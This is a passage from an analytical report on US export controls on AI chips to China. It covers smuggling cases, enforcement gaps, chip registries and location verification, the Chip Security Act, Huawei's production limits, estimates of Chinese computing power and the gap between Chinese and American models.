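The largest known evasion may be Huawei's use of other companies to order AI processor dies from TSMC, rather than any smuggling of chips. TSMC was forbidden to supply Huawei but made the dies without knowing who would use them. It alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and BIS responded by tightening its rules for foundries in January 2025. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. CNAS counts these dies as a separate source of Chinese computing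 power, and Epoch's estimate covers finished chips and servers moved into China, so the smuggling figures understate China's total gain from evasion.

Some small purchases leave a public trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their value is less than half of 1 per cent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese customs figures, which shows how little an outside investigator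 can see from trade documents.

Prosecutors can demand bank records and messages, so their cases are larger. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. He allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send controlled servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the arrest came roughly two years after the shipments, enough time for a buyer to train several generations of models on the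 chips.

The Supermicro case is about eight times as large. Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have housed them all, and that most continued to China. The original indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The December indictment adds a Chinese businessman who, according to prosecutors, financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged onward shipment. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also reports an allegation that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

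Megaspeed shows how slowly a case can move even when officials have a suspect. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The first charges to mention Megaspeed came 18 months later. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November 2026, although investigations continue. Democrats in Congress have asked Commerce whether officials halted its inquiry or handed it over, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

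### Who is responsible once a chip has been sold?

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but many pass through server makers, a few large distributors and a much larger number of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

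Under the EAR, a seller who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. A seller who sees a red flag, such as an order far larger than the customer could plausibly use, must ask questions. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans. Even so, a manufacturer whose chip changes hands three times can often say truthfully that it did not know the last buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a version of this argument to the Senate in December 2026, when he attributed diversion to the company's "customer's customer's customer".

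The resellers are liable as well, including foreign ones, because American export law applies to the chip wherever it goes. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to get the defendant into an American court, which is unlikely if the dealer stays in Shenzhen.

BIS has limited resources to police this trade. Its budget was $191 million in mid-2025, when CNAS calculated that its enforcement spending had fallen in real terms even as Congress and successive administrations gave it more to do. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough, because BIS also has outdated technology and inspections take a lot of staff time.

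Penalties have increased. The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and claims that fines across all export control cases, not only those involving chips, are 18 times what they were under President Biden. A single large settlement can make up most of such a total.

Whether penalties deter smuggling depends on how often smugglers pay them. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. If someone buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million to $200 million, which Epoch describes as the usual mark-up, the maximum fine is $200 million. With a one in four chance of paying it, the expected fine is $50 million, which equals the entire gross profit at the lower resale price and half of it at the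 higher one. The true chance of paying is probably much smaller, because Epoch's 25 per cent detection rate includes schemes known only from newspapers, and a shell company can disappear before BIS collects anything.

CNAS therefore recommends paying informants. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would reward people who report export violations. It is modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Smuggling on this scale requires accountants, warehouse staff and freight agents, and any of them could earn more by reporting a large scheme than by working for it.

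### Inspections and registries

An end-use check is an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. For chips, an inspector visits the data centre, compares a sample of serial numbers with the sales records and checks that the machines work. A good inspection provides strong evidence, but only about the data centre visited and only for the day of the visit.

The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants defeated inspections by replacing servers already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people who receive them, switch on the equipment and look for tampered labels. They also consider video inspections, which are cheaper but easier to fake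 now that AI can generate convincing live video.

Inspectors also need to know which chips a company should have. BIS's licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over time, but not what it should have now, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A chip registry would fill this gap by recording the serial number, owner and approved location of every controlled chip. It could reveal contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip, but a consistent entry could still be false. The registry would also be incomplete if foreign resellers failed to report sales.

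A registry becomes more useful in combination with random return requests, another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. The owner would get them back after staff had examined them. The sampling can be very small. If a company has lost a share *m* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

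1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Megaspeed's alleged shortfall was 50,000 chips out of 136,000, or about 37 per cent. At that rate, if BIS had asked to see seven chips chosen at random, there would have been a 96 per cent chance that at least one was missing. If only 5 per cent were missing, BIS would need to ask for about 60 to have the same chance of finding a gap.

The disruption would be minor, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators replaced 0.45 per cent a year. The deadline is a weaker safeguard, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours and a smuggler who found the right chip quickly might fly it back in time. Doing this repeatedly would be much harder if the cluster had been split among many buyers.

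### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification by signal delay relies on the speed of light as an upper limit on how fast a message can travel. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to an advanced chip. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret cryptographic key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

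Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in China, or it may be nearby on a slow connection. The method is therefore good at clearing honest owners with fast connections, which leaves inspectors fewer doubtful cases.

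The difficulty is deciding how slow a reply may be before it counts as a failure. Computers and networks add irregular delays, so the limit has to allow for the slowest honest reply. A dishonest operator can exploit that allowance by relaying the message from an approved site to a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the greatest distance that a relay can hide:

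Hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

If honest replies take between 4 and 14 milliseconds, the 10 milliseconds of slack can hide a relay of 1,000 kilometres. That is too short to reach China from Kuala Lumpur, but more than enough from Hanoi. Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that the reply avoids the operator's computers. In their simulations, ordinary 5G left 39 milliseconds of slack, while their design cut it to 2.6 and caught every relay attempt from 300 kilometres away. They simulated only one device on an otherwise idle network, and nobody can add the radio to chips already in use.

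Verifying a chip's location by timing its responses has other weaknesses. A chip can't respond until it is installed, so the method misses diversion before then. Someone who extracted a chip's key could make another machine respond in its place. An operator can also disconnect a smuggled chip from the internet, so a failure to respond has to have a consequence, such as an inspection or a refusal to sell the owner more chips. And a chip in Malaysia may still serve a customer in Beijing, which is a matter for the remote-access rule.

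The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have made a simple version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators can disable or remove it.

Hardware that won't run in prohibited locations would be harder to ignore, but most designs are far from ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that the most ambitious are the least mature. For example, a secure on-chip meter that counts calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that regulators should aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than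 wait for tamper-proof ones.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS can already make location checks a condition of an export licence. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 would oblige the Commerce Secretary to require, within a year, that exported AI chips have a reliable mechanism for detecting diversion. Members of both parties had introduced the bill in May 2025.

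The Chip Security Act lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Commerce could require chips to respond to landmark servers, or it could accept inspections or company statements instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Supermicro allegations strengthen this objection, but Commerce could address it by requiring unannounced visits in its rules.

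The chip industry has mostly objected that the tracking technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two positions are compatible if tracking is feasible but companies dislike the expense, or fear that foreign customers will distrust a chip that reports to an American server.

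The Megaspeed affair gave the bill momentum. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding it and related bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it, and for now no American law requires a chip to report its location.

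### Does smuggling make the controls pointless?

Critics can point to how common the trade has become. Chinese start-ups have told reporters that controlled chips are easy to get. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip far above the legal limit, was the most widely available model on the black market in mid-2025. If the top of Epoch's range is right, smuggled chips supply most of the computing power in China. The controls would then mainly be moving sales from Nvidia's authorised dealers to criminals, and the United States would lose whatever it could have learned from open sales.

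Defenders of the controls reply that smuggling makes chips more expensive and limits how many get through. The evidence for higher prices is fairly good. At a mark-up of 50 to 100 per cent, the same budget buys a third to a half fewer chips, although one large deal in Epoch's list carried a mark-up of only 28 per cent. A well-funded state laboratory can absorb the extra cost more easily than a start-up.

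The evidence on volume also favours the defenders. At the manufacturers' prices in Epoch's cases, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion to $17 billion over two years. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20 alone, a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened, between its launch in 2024 and the April 2025 ban. They would presumably have spent far more on Nvidia's best products if they could have ordered them openly. Epoch's median for the whole country is only about as much computing power as xAI, a single American developer, had at the end of 2025.

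But this limit on volume can change. Large orders attract attention, yet the Supermicro scheme allegedly reached $2.5 billion before anyone faced charges. Because each new generation of chips is faster, smugglers can deliver more computing power without moving more hardware. To hold smuggled computing power at its present level, enforcement would have to improve about as quickly as the chips do.

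How much the leakage matters also depends on what the controls are for. Officials who want to preserve an American lead can tolerate some smuggling, because a developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place to train a leading model, and an order of that size is difficult to hide. Officials who want to deny chips to the Chinese military have a much harder task. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven standard servers, which is enough for a weapons laboratory to run a capable model, and any inspection system would probably miss them.

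## How far have the controls held back China's computing power and models?

The controls have held back Chinese chip production a great deal and Chinese AI models much less. Their effect on China's total computing power is in between, because Chinese companies supplement domestic chips with foreign ones that they bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad.

### Why Chinese factories are stuck near 7 nanometres

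SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has no EUV lithography machines. It makes its best chips with older immersion machines, which can print features no smaller than about 36 nanometres in a single exposure, compared with about 10 for a standard EUV machine. To print finer features, SMIC needs several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which ruins chips.

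A name like "7 nanometre" labels a generation of technology, not a measurement of the chip, so transistor density is a better comparison. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20 per cent. Epoch expects SMIC to remain in the 5–7 nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

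Manufacturing defects are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, then

Share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch gives an example in which 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chip dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

Huawei's newest AI chip is slower than its last one, probably because Huawei made the dies smaller so that more of them would work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and Huawei relies much more on SMIC to make them. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 per cent.

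### Why memory is now the tighter limit

SMIC can still make many more AI dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips, because each chip also needs HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Chinese companies had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the deadline for full compliance. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

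Patel and colleagues, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, rated Chinese factories more highly than most American analysts do. They estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines before each round of controls, and Japan and the Netherlands often took six months or more to match new American rules. ASML could also still sell SMIC some immersion machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had unlimited memory, but they expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to supply only about 2 million memory stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

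Huawei has done better than that forecast, partly by using slower memory. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a low-power type that CXMT already makes in volume. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and it does limit the chips. They are reasonably good at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte of data fetched. They are much worse at generating the answer, because they must repeatedly reread the model from memory.

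### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each supply of memory can support. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
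| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the last column, a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.77, for a total of 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median is 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million much faster chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at the extremes of Epoch's range it would reach only 6 per cent.

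About two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 computing power depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. It calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. That somewhat understates what Huawei can produce, because it leaves out chips with low-power memory, which Huawei can make without smuggling. Chips with either kind of Chinese memory supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

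McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, reached similar shares with different chip counts. His median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, which gave it under 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1 per cent by 2027. When he doubled Huawei's production to test the conclusion, the shares were 5 per cent for 2025, 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. McGuire called the doubled figures "very aggressive", but the 800,000 chips he assumed for 2025 match Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's current estimates. His median for 2025 was therefore probably half the true figure, but doubling it makes little difference to the conclusion because Nvidia's lead is so large.

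These comparisons cover only Huawei and Nvidia, leaving out Google's own chips and China's smaller chip designers. They also use theoretical speeds, which overstate Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed. Epoch calculates that Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters to a company that mainly wants to run finished models.

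Huawei could narrow the gap as CXMT expands. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Huawei's supply of Chinese-made HBM. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its chips are improving faster. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall advantage in computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

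### How much computing power does China have?

Published estimates of China's total differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. ChinaTalk arrives at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and those from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Adding them back removes most of the disagreement:

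| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own | 1.1 million |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.2 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch's median) | 0.7 million |
| Total inside China | 2.0 million |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk's median) | 1.0 million |
| Total available to Chinese companies | 3.0 million |

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below the 2 million in the table. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million H100s.

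ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on demand, closely matches the first but is less helpful than that match suggests. ChinaTalk calculates that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. It raises this to 431,000 because chips serving users are busy only 55 per cent of the time, then adds 128,000 for training. It divides the total by 20 per cent, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment, and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

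That method allows for idle time twice, because the earlier steps already added chips that are waiting for work. Training uses the equivalent of 34,000 chips running all year, so about 271,000 are busy at any moment. Dividing this by 20 per cent gives a total of 1.4 million, though the author considers any figure from 10 to 30 per cent plausible.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the holdings of the main American cloud providers at 16 million. American companies therefore own seven or eight times as much computing power as there is in all of China. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

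If the chips that Chinese companies rent count as Chinese, and most of those chips belong to American owners, the ratio falls to about five to one. It could be lower still. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only place Chinese rentals between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that might be available to Chinese companies, and there is no evidence that they rent close to that much.

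### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Two government bodies have measured the gap more recently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests foreign models for overall ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the flagship model of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December,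 covers the latest model from Moonshot, another Beijing developer.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | Ability tested | Closest US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | None named | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
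| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It concludes that the gap has broadly held since. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the best closed model of June, though Anthropic had a more capable model by December. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

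Part of the variation comes from how evaluators date a model. Developers release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three solutions: using the nearest American model above it, using the nearest one below it, or fitting smooth curves to both countries' results. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The gap is therefore about eight months measured from GPT-5 and about five measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

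Some commentators think China has already caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind the US (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*).

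The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, gave a different picture. The evaluators asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5. This was a narrow test, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

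Gaps measured in percentages are even less reliable than gaps measured in months. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy, and developers can prepare for public tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

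### Why is the gap in models so small?

A simple calculation suggests that the gap in models should be wider. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the American stock grows at that rate and is 7.5 times as large as China's, then

Years behind = ln(7.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.8

China is still about a year and a half behind in computing power, even counting rented chips and using a ratio of five to one. Its models are only about a quarter to a half as far behind. This may be because a country can train one excellent model without matching its rival's total computing power, but several other explanations are also plausible.

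Chips bought before the rules tightened remain useful to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year when Nvidia could still sell those lightly modified versions. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites reports that it used them again for V4 in 2026, along with Huawei's 910C. Huawei's chip output also relied on earlier purchases, including more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for it in breach of the controls. These stocks have delayed the effect of the controls, but they will matter less as the chips age.

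**Smuggled and rented chips** make up over half of ChinaTalk's total and include the newest Nvidia products, which are the best for training. If these chips are the main reason the gap is small, the problem is more with the controls' coverage and enforcement than with the idea of restricting chips. In that case, the gap should widen if the November 2026 remote-access rule and better enforcement succeed.

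**More efficient training.** DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch's index. Grok 3, which the American developer xAI released a month later, scored 138.7. Epoch estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1. This is strong evidence that a developer can reach a given level with far less computing power than a competitor. It isn't evidence of a lasting Chinese advantage, because OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 in August 2025 with only slightly more computation than R1. American developers can apply the same techniques to many more chips, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why the gap stays small.

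**Learning from American models.** Chinese developers may also have gained from distillation, or training on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. It says the weakness of Moonshot's K3 model at hacking is consistent with the accusation. A distilled model might be weak at hacking because American developers block many requests for help with it, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may have concentrated on ordinary coding instead, and within three months its next model had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network-attack tests.

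Chinese models have followed American ones closely for three years but have never overtaken them on Epoch's index. Distillation fits this pattern well, because a distilled model has to come after the model it copies. Ordinary imitation would produce the same pattern, since repeating a success takes fewer resources than finding out what works. No one has published an estimate of how many months of the gap each explanation accounts for.

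### Does scarcity hurt training or everyday use?

Most of China's AI computing goes to running models for users, so a general shortage should affect that use first. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users requires about seven times as many chips as training. Training even a leading model takes only a small part of the national computing total. If 2 million H100s could all work together, they would supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek needed for V3 in under an hour and a half.

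There is some direct evidence of a chip shortage. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after it released R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers cites Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, who suggested in 2025 that the lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption or make it more expensive. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire attributes this gap mainly to the chip shortage.

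Yet media reports suggest that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be idle. There could still be a shortage if the chips are in the wrong places. State-owned telecoms companies bought many of them and have often managed their data centres badly. A medium-sized site may also not be reliable enough to serve a popular model.

Training models on Chinese chips is harder than running them on those chips. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek designed V4 to serve users on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the start. Running models is therefore limited more by the number of chips available, and training more by their quality. As Huawei increases production, the shortage should ease for running models before it does for training.

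### What would China have had without the controls?

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls, so any estimate of their effect depends on assumptions about which controls would have been absent and how Chinese companies would have responded.

The simplest way to estimate the controls' effect is to assume that Nvidia could sell freely to China. McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies bought the same share of its computing power in 2026, they would get 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, two to three times the total now in China. At about $40,000 for a B300, this would cost them $52 billion to $65 billion. They might not have wanted to spend that much, and the Chinese government might not have let them become so dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia can barely keep up with American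 demand, so it would have had to divert many of these chips from American data centres. If so, the controls have increased America's supply as well as reducing China's.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei could produce 5 million Ascend chips if memory were not a limit but the other controls stayed in place. Those chips would supply about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's actual output in 2026. The SemiAnalysis estimate assumes that SMIC devotes much more of its capacity to AI chips, that its yields keep improving, and that Huawei can package and sell all the chips.

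The two results can't be added together. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they would have less reason to buy Huawei's.

The historian Chris Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, goes back further, to the EUV machine that SMIC tried to buy. He argues as follows:

1. Without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more.
2. The Chinese government would have increased its investment in SMIC, because the company would have had a chance of competing with the leaders.
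3. SMIC would probably have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or any other company except TSMC.
4. Western companies would have invested less, expecting SMIC to push down prices, as Chinese factories have already done for older types of chip.
5. CXMT would also have had access to better machines and would be closer to making the best HBM.

The first step is well supported, because the Dutch government blocked a sale. The third is much less certain, because having EUV machines is not enough to match TSMC. Samsung and Intel both have them and are still well behind.

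The second step is also open to question, because the controls gave Beijing a reason to invest. Miller's scenario is most convincing if SMIC had received its EUV machines but Huawei had still lost access to TSMC, because SMIC would then have had both the equipment and a guaranteed market. If the United States had let Huawei keep using TSMC, SMIC would have had to compete for its most important Chinese customer. Even without the third step, SMIC would probably be making better chips than it does now, since several exposures are a poor substitute for EUV.

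The controls' effect on China's models is even harder to estimate than their effect on its computing power. Miller concludes that the chip controls have not seriously slowed improvement in the quality of Chinese models. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R2 and V4 would already have been available if Huawei could have built enough chips. The failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips supports the view that the controls caused some delay, but it involves only one developer and does not show how long the delay was.

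Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models can't show whether the controls held China back, because it begins in 2023, after the main chip controls took effect. A steady gap of several months might mean that the controls had little effect, or that they kept China from catching up. Huawei's supply of foreign memory chips is running out, and the remote-access rule starts to apply to existing data centres in February 2027. If Chinese models are no further behind a year or two after that, and smuggling has not grown to compensate, computing power probably matters less to model quality than the designers of the controls believed.

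## How has China responded, and is it better to sell it some chips or none?

China has tried to reduce its need for American chips and has restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. It has also turned away most of the Nvidia chips that the United States has recently been willing to sell it, so the American argument about chip sales now depends partly on what Beijing will let in.

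### Buying Chinese

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70 per cent of core components and basic materials within ten years. Spending grew after the controls. The fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two rounds together.

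This money did little to change what AI developers bought while they could still choose. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, estimates that it held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Nvidia's chips were faster, and engineers had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips.

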